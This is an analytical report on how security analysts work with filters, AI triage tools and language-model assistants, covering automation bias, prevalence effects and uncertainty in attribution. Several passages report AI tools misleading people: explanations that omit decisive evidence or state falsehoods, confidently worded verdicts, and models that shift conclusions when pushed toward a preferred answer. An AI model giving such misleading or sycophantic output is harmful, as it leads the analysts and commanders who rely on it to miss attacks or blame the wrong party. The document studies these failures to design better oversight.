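Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in human-machine teams, in which the operator becomes more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. Good filters may still be worth using despite this effect.

Suppose an operator without a filter receives 1,000 attacks among 9,000 harmless emails and misses 20 percent of the attacks. A filter then stops 95 percent of the attacks. The remaining 50 make up about one in 180 of the emails the operator sees, down from one in ten, and the operator's miss rate rises to 60 percent.

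| | Missed without the filter | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 950 attacks the filter can stop | 190 | 0 |
| 50 attacks it can't stop | 10 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 30 |

If all attacks do equal damage, the filter is clearly worth having, because even an operator who missed every remaining attack would let through only 50. But the operator's miss rate has tripled for the attacks that the filter doesn't stop.

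Those 50 are unlikely to be a random sample. Sawyer and colleagues note that most intrusion detection compares activity with the signatures of known attacks, so even a slight change to an attack's code may prevent detection. People have to catch a new kind of attack until someone has written a defence against it. A state intelligence service can afford to keep developing new tools. If all its attacks pass the filter, they all belong in the second row of the table, and the filter has raised the service's success rate from 20 to 60 percent by removing everyone else's attacks.

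The filter prevents 190 misses in the first row and adds 20 in the second, so it increases total damage if the average attack in the second row does more than 9.5 times as much harm as the average attack in the first. A difference that large is plausible on a military network, where the first row might be ordinary fraud and the second an intruder reading data on fuel movements.

The tripling is an assumption, and the baggage experiment suggests a smaller rise. If the miss rate rose by about 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence, it would go from 20 to roughly 38 percent, and the break-even ratio would be about 21. The example also probably overstates how well the unfiltered operator would do. Someone facing 1,000 attacks would have more to investigate and less time for each, and the Air Force volunteers did much worse when the list moved faster. Both corrections weaken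 the case for doing without the filter, though neither removes the problem in the second row.

Real incident records would not isolate the effect of rarity on operators, because an attack good enough to pass the filter may also be better at fooling people. If a unit's operators miss most of the attacks that get through, the unit can't tell from the miss rate alone whether the cause is rarity or the quality of the attacks.

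The rarity of attacks may also increase the risk in software that learns from operators' verdicts, such as Sophos's alert-sorting system. Caplin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026) warn that the prevalence effect biases people who label rare events, such as fraud, for AI systems.

An adversary might cause the effect deliberately by making real attacks a smaller share of what defenders have to examine. Sawyer and Hancock consider that a force could also do this to its own opponents. Their experiment shows that the attack rate matters in a simulated inbox, but it doesn't show that anyone could control the rate in a working security operations centre. Still, Sawyer and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily add harmless events, while a defender who adds artificial attacks has to accept some drawbacks.

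### Would trained analysts do better?

The size of the effect in trained military analysts is unknown. Sawyer and Hancock tested students doing office work, so their result is a better guide to headquarters staff than to the analysts who protect them. The Air Force volunteers came from base personnel and the local population, and had 15 minutes of training. They also had three seconds to respond to each match, whereas an analyst with a suspicious email can look up the sender or phone the recipient.

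Expertise alone probably won't keep analysts from missing rare attacks, since radiologists also miss more when targets are rare. High stakes don't seem to protect people either. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss the more dangerous hazards less often overall, but still miss more of them when they are rare. Knowing their own network may help analysts more, though no experiment here tested whether it offsets the effect of rarity.

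Attacks are also far rarer in practice than in any of these experiments. At the Illinois computing centre, about one alert in 10,000 related to a successful attack, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Sawyer and Hancock used. Extending their curve to that rate would be a guess.

### Planted attacks, feedback and shorter watches

Because weapons are rare in airport baggage, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-rays of some ordinary bags, and a message reveals the test once the screener has responded. A cyber unit could similarly plant harmless imitations of attacks in its queue. There is some support for expecting a benefit, since Sawyer (2015) found in doctoral research that more frequent targets improved accuracy in several tasks, including one involving a cyberattack. Participants other than the Air Force volunteers also reported a heavier workload.

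It would take many test attacks to make a difference. In the email example, raising the share of attacks from about 0.6 to 5 percent would take about 424 tests, more than eight for each real attack that got past the filter. Returning the share to the original 10 percent would take 950, one for each attack the filter removed.

Sawyer and colleagues add an older warning that artificial signals increase false alarms. In the example, if the reluctant operator went back to reporting as freely as before, the hit rate would double and the operator would catch 20 more of the 50 real attacks. But false reports would rise from about 235 to 1,800, nearly 80 more for each extra attack caught. The tests also have to resemble attacks that nobody has seen yet, or operators will get better only at spotting tests. Someone also has to make sure that a planted attack never leads an officer to disconnect a working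 computer.

Office phishing tests don't settle whether planting attacks at a high rate would work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They judged the training of limited value and found no significant relationship between recent annual training and failing a test. But ten extra emails in eight months hardly change how rare phishing is, so the trial is weak evidence either way. Even a few planted attacks would still help a supervisor estimate the operators' hit rate.

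Feedback may make operators more likely to miss rare attacks. In laboratory experiments where people classified colours or shapes, those who received feedback became less willing to report rare targets, while those without it became more willing. When nearly every item is harmless, nearly all the feedback encourages the operator to be less suspicious. Planted attacks would provide at least some feedback that encourages more suspicion. Another option is to show advice next to the message. *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load* (Sarno, 2020) found that embedded phishing tips can improve performance.

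To limit fatigue, Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts because performance dropped in the last ten minutes of their experiment. They did not test such shifts, and a twelve-hour watch would need 24 of them at each desk, with a handover between each. Moving people between duties might be more practical, since performance on some complex, varied tasks declines little or not at all over time. However, rested operators can still miss rare attacks. The volunteers who had the fast list and few matches caught only 60 percent of the matches in their first ten minutes.

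Slowing the list helped volunteers more than rest could have. When they had 7.5 seconds for each update instead of 3.75, they caught 89 percent of matches, whether matches were rare or common. A unit can give its operators more time by hiring more of them or by removing harmless items from the queue, although removing items requires another filter.

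## AI tools that recommend a verdict

Some triage software sorts alerts and also labels each one "benign" or "malicious", which the analyst can accept or overrule. This is level 4 on the ten-level scale, at which the software makes a single suggestion and a human stays in the loop. How much the analyst contributes depends largely on what the screen shows besides the label.

### One alert on three screens

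In an invented example, an alert appears at 02:10 because an account has read 40,000 files on a base's file server. The account belongs to the backup software, which reads those files every night at about two, but tonight the login came from a desktop computer in the vehicle workshop. An intruder has stolen the account's password and is copying the files.

A screen that shows only raw evidence gives the analyst the login records, the file counts and the account's history. To catch an intruder, the analyst has to notice where the login came from. A tired analyst may recognise the account name and close the alert, while a careful one may spend twenty minutes on a similar alert that needed only two minutes. Analysts may also reach different verdicts from the same records.

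Suppose the screen shows "Benign, 96%" instead, and the analyst has to click to see the records. The software has processed hundreds of alerts about this account, all of them harmless. The obvious error is to close the alert without checking the records. An analyst who remembers two wrong verdicts from last month may make the opposite error and ignore the figure even when it is informative. The figure may mean that 96 of every 100 alerts with this score proved harmless, or it may be an internal score that nobody has compared with outcomes.

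A written explanation might read: "Benign. This account belongs to the backup software, which reads these files nightly at about this time. The volume is normal." The reasons given are all true, but they omit the workshop computer. An analyst who checks the explanation instead of the alert will find no errors and close the alert with more confidence than the bare figure would have given. An explanation written by a language model may also contain a false statement, such as that the login came from the backup server, which the analyst could catch only by checking the login record.

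### The first wrong verdict

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) studied what people do when a dependable aid fails for the first time. Participants diagnosed problems in a process control simulation. A control group worked without help, while the others had a decision aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

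People were faster and more accurate and had a lighter workload when the aid was right. When it failed, all three got worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When the aid disappeared, people took longer and lost some accuracy, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency.

A likely reason is that people notice when advice is missing and start diagnosing for themselves, whereas wrong advice looks just like right advice. US Patriot missile crews had that problem in 2003, when they fired on friendly aircraft that their system had classified as threats. In the backup example, the analyst would probably have checked the login records if the verdict had been left blank. This doesn't apply when a detector raises no alert at all, because the analyst then has no blank verdict to notice.

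The experiment measured a single failure after a perfect run, so participants had little reason to expect it. A triage tool that errs every week should make analysts warier, but only if someone discovers the errors. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a slide talk by Wickens (2021), compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The more a tool helps when it is right, the more it tends to hurt when it fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites research that fits this. People caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people working manually.

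Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They traced both problems largely to attention. A second analyst therefore adds little by signing off the backup alert after reading the same explanation, but might catch the intruder by opening the login records without seeing the verdict.

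*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that in medicine, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once and their shift is ending. Nobody has shown that the same holds for security alerts, but a benign verdict similarly gives a busy analyst a reason to stop looking.

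*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable. The Army aviators described earlier used their automation about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90 percent, so low use won't reliably expose a bad aid. The 70 to 75 percent threshold does not apply directly to cyber defence, where attacks are so rare that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a tool.

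### What analysts want from automation

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday of the University of Tulsa have produced much of the writing on this problem in security operations centres. Their *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) reviewed 48 papers and derived requirements for tools from them. For example, a tool should justify its recommendations and disclose the options it rejected. It should also report its reliability, meaning its record over time, separately from its confidence in a particular recommendation. In the backup example, a tool with an excellent record on this account should still have had low confidence that night. The requirements are sensible, but the review did not test whether analysts make fewer mistakes with tools that meet them.

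*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) recommends that centres choose carefully which tasks and processes to automate, appraise how the automation performs and train analysts to use it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that training alone will not be enough. Appraisal looks more promising because it can reveal wrong verdicts that analysts would otherwise never hear about.

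Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts on how people and automation should divide tasks at two stages of incident response. Analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little desire for anything in between, which is where verdict tools fall.

One possible explanation is that a mixed arrangement gives the analyst the dullest part of the work. The software reaches the verdict, and the analyst has to check it and takes the blame if it is wrong. But the survey measured preferences, and people can prefer an arrangement that lets more attacks through. Tilbury and Flowerday advise centres to introduce automation gradually rather than give analysts one extreme or the other.

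A smaller survey suggests that analysts are wary of letting software decide. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid, 2025) surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals, recruited mostly through LinkedIn, about machine learning tools. Only 19 percent reported high trust in AI recommendations, and 57 percent had no formal training in AI. "I trust it for correlation, not for action," one wrote. Lee and See call this kind of trust, which varies by function, high functional specificity. Stated trust may not predict what analysts do, however, as it did not for the Army aviators.

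### Assertive wording

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied behaviour in a simulated operations centre. Each participant worked alone through a sequence of alerts that included harmless activity, real attacks and misleading cases. An AI tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a short explanation and cues about its confidence. The researchers logged decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, and asked participants from time to time to explain their reasoning.

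Participants were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when they justified accepting its advice. As the session went on, many drifted towards accepting recommendations automatically and checked them less, a habit that tended to persist. A run of high-confidence recommendations sped up this drift, while more varied confidence seemed to slow it. Others, who saw a misleading recommendation early, tended to remain sceptical and overrode the tool even after it had improved.

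These results are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any test statistics. Not all participants were professional analysts, and each completed only one session. The comparison by early experience is also hard to interpret. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, and the system behaved the same way for everyone, so all participants should have met the same early errors. Those who "encountered" them may have been the ones who noticed them, and people who notice errors early may already be more sceptical. To show that early errors cause lasting distrust, researchers would have to expose a randomly chosen group of participants to them and compare that group with the rest.

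The study is still useful to designers. If wording changes how readily people accept advice of the same quality, a tool should use assertive language only where its record justifies it. A language model can write "this is clearly routine backup activity" as easily as "this may be routine", so nobody should assume that its wording reflects the strength of the evidence.

### Language models on shift

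When analysts choose what to ask a language model, they seem to ask for help with evidence more often than for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts submitted over ten months. That is about seven queries per analyst a month, so most alerts can't have involved the model. The analysts used it on demand to make sense of data and build context. About 31 percent of the queries were about what a command meant, as cited in a later study.

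CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that published the study, reported that analysts preferred to receive evidence and context for making their own decisions. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* reported that the analysts worked in the Irish and Canadian centres of eSentire, a security firm and partner in the trial, and used ChatGPT-4 mainly for low-risk, routine tasks. The logs record what analysts asked for but not whether the answers improved their decisions. Much more capable models have appeared since.

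Interviews suggest that analysts are still reluctant to let AI tools reach verdicts. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models, between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they delegated more, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks through over-reliance. They were still very willing to adopt the models because they felt that competition left them little choice. Military commanders may feel similar pressure when their opponents automate.

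*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an assistant in use. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in the operations centre of a large American university and built an assistant around the job they were doing. Given a ticket, the centre's record of an alert, the assistant looks up outside addresses in threat intelligence services. It then searches the logs for the internal computer involved and traces that computer to a person, with each lookup depending on the last. Finally, it drafts a report for an analyst, who decides how to close the ticket.

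Experienced analysts could use the assistant on live tickets during the final four months. In more than 90 percent of cases, they reused its output in the closing report. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users spent 30 to 50 percent less time on each ticket. They attribute adoption chiefly to how easily analysts could verify the output. The assistant presented evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, and a later version attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted.

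Those figures measure use and speed, not accuracy. The study had no control group, and analysts chose when to use the assistant, so they may have picked tickets that suited it. The time saving is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Most tickets at the centre were harmless, so an analyst who accepted every draft verdict of "benign" would usually have been right.

The design has features that a military unit might want. The model runs on a computer inside the centre, which keeps internal addresses and names on the organisation's own network. It can only read from other systems, so a bad run wastes an investigation but can't disconnect anything. Analysts could also rewrite the instructions that determine the order of the lookups and when the assistant drops a line of inquiry. Those who shaped the assistant more became more comfortable trusting it, but an analyst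 who normally stops looking once there is an innocent explanation could write that habit into the instructions. In the backup example, the assistant would then stop before it reached the workshop computer, and its agreement with the analyst would not be evidence that the analyst was right.

Fewer studies compare people with and without a language model. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that non-experts classified phishing emails and intrusions better with a language-model assistant. This result is encouraging for a unit with many beginners, but it is weaker evidence about analysts who already know their network. Banstola and colleagues also describe a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, while analysts working with a model could produce more readable and consistent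 summaries with less effort.

Vendors report more favorable results. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for this work, cites a Cloud Security Alliance study of 148 analysts and claims major gains in speed and accuracy. In its article, the company says in one place that 94 percent of the analysts viewed AI more positively after using such an agent, and in another that they rated AI 94 percent more positively. The two claims differ, and neither measures missed attacks. The literature survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

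### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can make an analyst more likely to accept a verdict without helping them judge whether it is right. The text about the backup software would give the same reason to believe "benign" whether the login came from the backup server or the workshop, so it can't help the analyst tell the two cases apart.

The effect is easy to miss in a unit's statistics. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 alerts benign, but 10 of them are attacks. For each alert, the analyst either accepts the verdict and closes the alert or passes it on. The table compares three hypothetical versions of the tool.

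| | Harmless alerts closed (of 990) | Attacks closed (of 10) | Verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 891 | 4 | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Persuasive explanation | 970 | 8 | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Explanation that is easy to check | 970 | 2 | 97.2% | 97.8% |

The analyst accepts verdicts at nearly the same rate with either explanation, and overall accuracy is also nearly the same. But the analyst catches two attacks with the persuasive explanation and eight with the checkable one. Accuracy rises in both cases because nearly all the verdicts are right, so accepting more of them is usually correct. On a batch of hard alerts where the tool is right only half the time, accepting more verdicts overall would not improve accuracy, because the analyst would accept an extra wrong verdict for each extra right one. A useful explanation has to widen the gap between how often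 people accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones.

Defenders of explanations can reply that good explanations make verdicts easier to check. An analyst with a minute per alert will not search five systems to test a verdict, but may well glance at a screenshot. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that people are particularly likely to become complacent with a reliable aid when it does not explain its behaviour. The experience of Banstola and colleagues also fits this argument, at least for adoption.

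An explanation helps only when it points to evidence that could prove the verdict wrong. "Login source: workshop desktop. Usual source: backup server" takes a few seconds to read and would probably have stopped the analyst from closing the alert. Many explanations in use are less helpful. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool whose explanations were little used and did not improve analysts' accuracy. It also cites research showing that generic explanation techniques often fail analysts under time pressure, who need short explanations they can act on.

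### When a confidence figure helps

Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident, so that people follow weak advice less readily. This works only if the stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. About 4 in 100 alerts marked "benign, 96%" should turn out to be attacks.

If so, the analyst can apply the earlier rule for when an alert is worth checking. At a 4 percent chance of attack, checking is worthwhile if the benefit of catching an attack is more than 25 times the burden of a check, which is surely true on a military network. A reading of "benign, 96%" is therefore a reason to open the records, even though it seems reassuring. Showing it as "1 in 25 of these is an attack" might make the need to check harder to overlook.

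Now suppose the screen shows a 99.9 percent chance that an alert is harmless when the real figure is 96 percent. If catching an attack is worth 100 checks, the analyst should check any alert with more than a 1 percent chance of being an attack. The displayed figure implies a 0.1 percent chance, so a rational analyst skips the alert, even though the real chance is 4 percent. Vigilance training can't fix this mistake because it comes from the displayed figure, not from inattention.

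A confidence figure can also match the error rate and still be useless. If 96 percent of alerts are harmless, a tool that marks every one "96%" is right on average but doesn't help anyone choose which to open. Averages are especially misleading for difficult cases. In one ship navigation experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers made the automated advice wrong more often on harder problems because they considered that highly plausible for real automation. To be of much use, a confidence figure has to be lower for hard alerts, but an unfamiliar attack may receive a confident verdict because it resembles something routine.

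Verifying the figure takes more work than most centres are likely to do. If a unit re-examines a random sample of *n* closed alerts and finds no attacks, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of attacks among closed alerts is below 3/*n*. To support a claim of 99.9 percent, examiners skilled enough to recognise an attack would have to re-examine about 3,000 alerts and find none. That would take 100 hours at two minutes per alert, and the result might no longer hold once the opponent changed methods. Words such as "probably" in intelligence reports are even harder to check against outcomes.

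### Judging first, contrary evidence and abstention

A unit could require analysts to record their own verdict before they see the tool's. If an analyst misses 20 percent of attacks and the tool misses 5 percent, and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent. An attack that imitates a nightly backup is likely to fool both, so the real gain would be smaller. The analyst would also have to investigate every alert in full, so the tool would save no time on judgement. Software can still fetch the evidence, as it did at the university, and give the analyst a fixed checklist. According to the 2026 survey of alert screening, explicit structure of this kind measurably improves analysts' consistency.

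Analysts could judge a random sample of alerts, say one in twenty, before seeing the tool's verdict, which would take less time than doing so for every alert. This would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the tool, but the tool's verdict could still sway their judgment on the remaining alerts.

Showing contrary evidence takes less time. Next to a "benign" verdict, the tool would list the evidence that fits it worst, which in this example is the unfamiliar login source. This extends Tilbury and Flowerday's requirement that tools disclose rejected options. However, almost every alert has something odd about it. If each benign verdict comes with an oddity that turns out not to matter, analysts will learn to skip them, much as they skip alerts from a rule that is usually wrong. A designer would do better to show only facts that would change the verdict if they had no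 innocent explanation. The tool can show these facts only if it has checked for them, so a tool that never compared login sources could not flag an unfamiliar one.

Abstention has the most direct experimental support of the three, because Wickens and colleagues found that people cope much better with missing advice than with wrong advice. Suppose the tool withholds its 100 least certain verdicts on the table's 1,000 alerts, and those 100 alerts include 6 of the 10 attacks. The analyst then has a short queue in which 6 percent of alerts are attacks instead of 1 percent, which should also reduce the prevalence effect. The other 900 alerts still carry a benign verdict, but 4 of them are attacks. The analyst is even less likely to find these, because they make up fewer than one in 200 of the remaining alerts.

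The tool is confident and wrong on those four alerts, and the backup alert might well be one of them. Abstention can't help there, because it depends on the same judgement that failed. A line showing the unfamiliar login source might help, and so might an analyst who happened to draw that alert for a blind review. None of the security studies above compared these remedies on the same alerts. A unit that could make only one change would probably gain most from abstention if its tool's confidence is well tested. If it is untested, showing the login source is the safer place to start.

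## Shared evidence and stated uncertainty in cyber intelligence

One analyst can usually find the records needed to judge a single alert. But an intrusion that lasts for weeks leaves traces on several networks and across many shifts, and often no one has seen them all. Intelligence analysts have to combine those traces, work out who is responsible and tell a commander how sure they are. The design of their software affects how they share the evidence and how much of their uncertainty they convey to the commander.

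### Three clues to one intrusion

In an invented example, three analysts watch different parts of a military supply network. On Monday, the first sees a clerk at a fuel depot reset a password at 3 a.m. On Wednesday, the second sees the clerk's account log in to a maintenance server. On Saturday, the third sees that server send a small encrypted file to an unfamiliar address. Each event could be innocent, but together they suggest that an intruder is stealing data. All three analysts have also seen a noisy, unsuccessful attempt to guess passwords on the depot's public website.

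Groups tend to discuss what most members already know and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists call this information pooling bias, and researchers have observed it in medical, military and intelligence teams, and in juries. For example, cyber analysts might spend most of their weekly meeting on an attack on a website because everyone has seen it and has something to add.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each analyst has a 50 percent chance of raising any item they know about, regardless of what the others do. The chance that someone raises the website attack, which all three know about, is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. The chance that all three separate clues come up, when each is known to only one analyst, is 0.5³, or about 12 percent. The team can therefore miss the intrusion even if nobody is careless or secretive. In a real meeting, one clue may remind a colleague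 of another, but only if the colleague sees the connection.

### Thirty teams with slides, a wiki or linked cards

In *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*, Rajivan (2014) tested 30 teams of three on a task much like this one. The participants were students with little or no experience of cyber defence who first received training on networks and attacks. In each of two missions, every member studied eight attack descriptions alone for ten minutes. The team then had 25 minutes to discuss them and work out which belonged to large-scale attacks.

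Each team member had eight descriptions. Four concerned attacks that at least one teammate had also seen, and two concerned unrelated incidents. The other two were clues that no teammate had, one for each of two hidden attacks. To piece together either attack, the team needed a clue from each of its three members.

Every team used PowerPoint slides in the first mission. In the second, ten teams kept the slides, ten used a wiki and ten used a prototype that Rajivan designed to counter the bias. The prototype showed each description as a card and drew lines between related cards. It faded cards that the team had already discussed at length, and members could hide cards they had finished with. Rajivan reasoned that people otherwise keep returning to whatever is in front of them and easy to talk about.

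Experimenters listened and logged every mention of a description. In the first mission, 63 percent of mentions concerned shared attacks and 16 percent concerned unshared clues. The second mission produced these averages:

| | Slides | Wiki | Linked cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that concerned shared attacks | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| Mentions that concerned unshared clues | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| Detection score for shared attacks | 9.6 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
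| Detection score for unshared clues | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The maximum total score was 18, matching the 12 shared descriptions and 6 unshared clues each team held. Teams with linked cards detected significantly more unshared clues than either other group, and they did not report a heavier workload. The wiki was no better than the slides, so a unit can't expect much from just giving analysts somewhere to post their findings.

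The journal version, *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), reports that teams were three times more likely to discuss commonly known incidents. That ratio overstates the bias, because half of the 24 descriptions in a team's reports were shared and only a quarter were unshared clues. A team that mentioned every description equally often would have a ratio of two to one. By that standard, the linked cards removed the bias. Rajivan concluded that some bias remained, and a standard of equal attention to each incident supports this. The 12 shared descriptions covered only five different attacks, so a team meeting this second standard would devote 29 percent of its mentions to shared attacks and 35 percent to unshared clues. The second standard is closer to what a unit wants, because repeating a known incident adds little.

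More seriously, the links between cards were drawn by hand to fit the scenario. The experiment shows that people use correct links, but not that software can find them. On a working network, software would also link many innocent events, since most accounts log in to some server every day. The prototype also combined three features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lines from that of fading or hiding cards.

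A display can link only the clues that analysts enter, and practising analysts, unlike the students, may have reasons to withhold them. Rajivan describes workplaces that award bonuses and promotions for the attacks an individual detects, which encourages analysts to save what they know for later.

A language model could read all three analysts' reports and detect that the same account and server appear in them, but it might also discourage people from adding what they alone know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people an AI system's reasoning increases their trust but makes them less likely to use knowledge that only they have. In the depot example, the first analyst may know that the clerk was on leave that Monday, but may not think to mention it if the model's fluent account attributes the password reset to a forgotten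 password.

### From 0.63 to a name

Suppose that the team does connect the clues, and software then helps to identify the intruder. The logs are incomplete, but they give a probability of 0.9 that the maintenance server contacted a particular outside server. An intelligence database gives a probability of 0.7 that the outside server belongs to a known group, here called Group X. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is

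0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The commander's display shows only "Group X".

Independence means that learning whether the contact took place would not change the estimate of who owns the outside server. It may not hold. If Group X is known to target fuel depots, contact from a depot makes its ownership of the server more likely. The general rule is

P(contact and ownership) = P(contact) × P(ownership | contact),

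where the last term is the probability of ownership given that the contact took place. In this example the assumption hardly matters, because the answer has to lie between 0.60 and 0.70 however the two claims are related. It matters more in a longer chain. Five claims at 0.9 each give 0.59 if they are independent, but anything from 0.5 to 0.9 if they are not.

The 0.63 is the probability that the first two claims are both true, not that Group X carried out the intrusion. Another group may have rented the server or broken into it. If there is a 0.8 chance that Group X itself was using the server at the time, given that the first two claims are true, the probability that all three claims are true is about 0.5. Group X could still be responsible if the logs are wrong about this contact, so disproving one of the claims would not rule it out.

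An intelligence report can lose its stated uncertainty before it reaches the commander, without anyone making an obvious mistake. The database stores the figure 0.7 but exports only a label, and the display attaches that label to the maintenance server. A language model, asked for a one-line summary, writes that Group X has compromised the fuel network. The briefing officer repeats that line because it is clear and short.

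How much this matters depends on the decision. The commander can isolate the maintenance server knowing only that it is probably sending data to a stranger, but needs every step of the reasoning to be sound before accusing a government or attacking Group X's servers. A display showing both figures would make clear that ownership is the weaker claim, and that another day spent on the depot's logs would do little to strengthen it. Naming the wrong group can also harm the defence, because a protection team searching for Group X's usual tools may overlook those the real intruder left.

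### Rules for expressing doubt

US intelligence agencies have rules against this kind of omission. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to explain the uncertainty behind their major judgements and assess plausible alternatives. It also gives probability words fixed ranges, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely", so the 0.63 in the example is "likely". The same standards cover visual material. A finished intelligence product that showed only "Group X" would therefore break the rules, but a live display in an operations centre may not count as a finished product.

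The directive's probability words are meant for readers and work badly as inputs to a calculation. If contact is "very likely", ownership is "likely", and the two are independent, the probability of both is between 0.44 and 0.76. The low end of that range is what the directive calls "unlikely". Software should therefore use numbers at every step and convert only the final result to a word.

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst might call the chain "likely" but have low confidence in that estimate because the 0.7 comes from one old report. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

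Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion between them. In a paper written in 2019 and later released, the National Intelligence University (2024) noted that the same factors tend to determine both. It also found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". A language model trained on such reports to add confidence levels would probably default to "moderate" too.

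In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, alone or next to words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. Intelligence analysts tested by Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, were more sensitive to probabilities expressed in words than to those shown by thickness, though words had no such advantage over darkness. This result is a reason not to draw weak links as thin lines if uncertainty is added to Rajivan's cards. Fainter lines could also confuse people, because the prototype already used fading to mark what the team had discussed. Printing a number such as "0.7" on the line would avoid both problems.

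### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

The most direct evidence about how decision-makers receive such assessments comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, produced the study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a threat to election security, using made-up output from a plausible machine learning classifier.

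The officials examined the AI output much more closely than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They saw the output as a good reason to investigate but not enough to justify high-stakes action. In the depot example, a commander who shared this attitude would accept the contact more readily than the name.

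But these officials knew that the output came from AI and that researchers were watching them. A commander who sees "Group X" on an ordinary display lacks both of these reasons to be careful. Most research participants thought a final report would rarely need to say anything about AI beyond the fact that analysts had used it. Hughes and colleagues also limited their study to strategic decisions, so it is a weaker guide to how a watch officer with ten minutes to act would respond.

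Hughes and colleagues describe a deliberate way to simplify technical uncertainty. The analyst reduces measures such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data to two ratings, for accuracy and for consistency over time, and then combines them into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps determine the wording of the final assessment. Busy readers need something this short, and the UK's intelligence reports already combine several kinds of doubt in a similar way. However, a single rating can't show which claim in a chain is weak.

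To limit the loss, Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the main text simple and supplying technical details on request, which depends on someone asking. In the exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and parts of it excluded the others. One official admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they didn't feel able to decide. The people who most need the missing caveats may be the least likely to request them, which is a reason to keep at least the weakest point in the evidence in the main text.

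The study predates the wide use of language models in intelligence work, and most of the newer evidence comes from related tasks. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that language-model assistants improved people's forecasts, but the participants were not intelligence analysts. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on synthetic data with known answers. The models most likely to be right when asked neutrally were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. An officer who asks for evidence that Group X was responsible may therefore get a different assessment from one who asks who was responsible, and using a more capable model won't necessarily prevent this.

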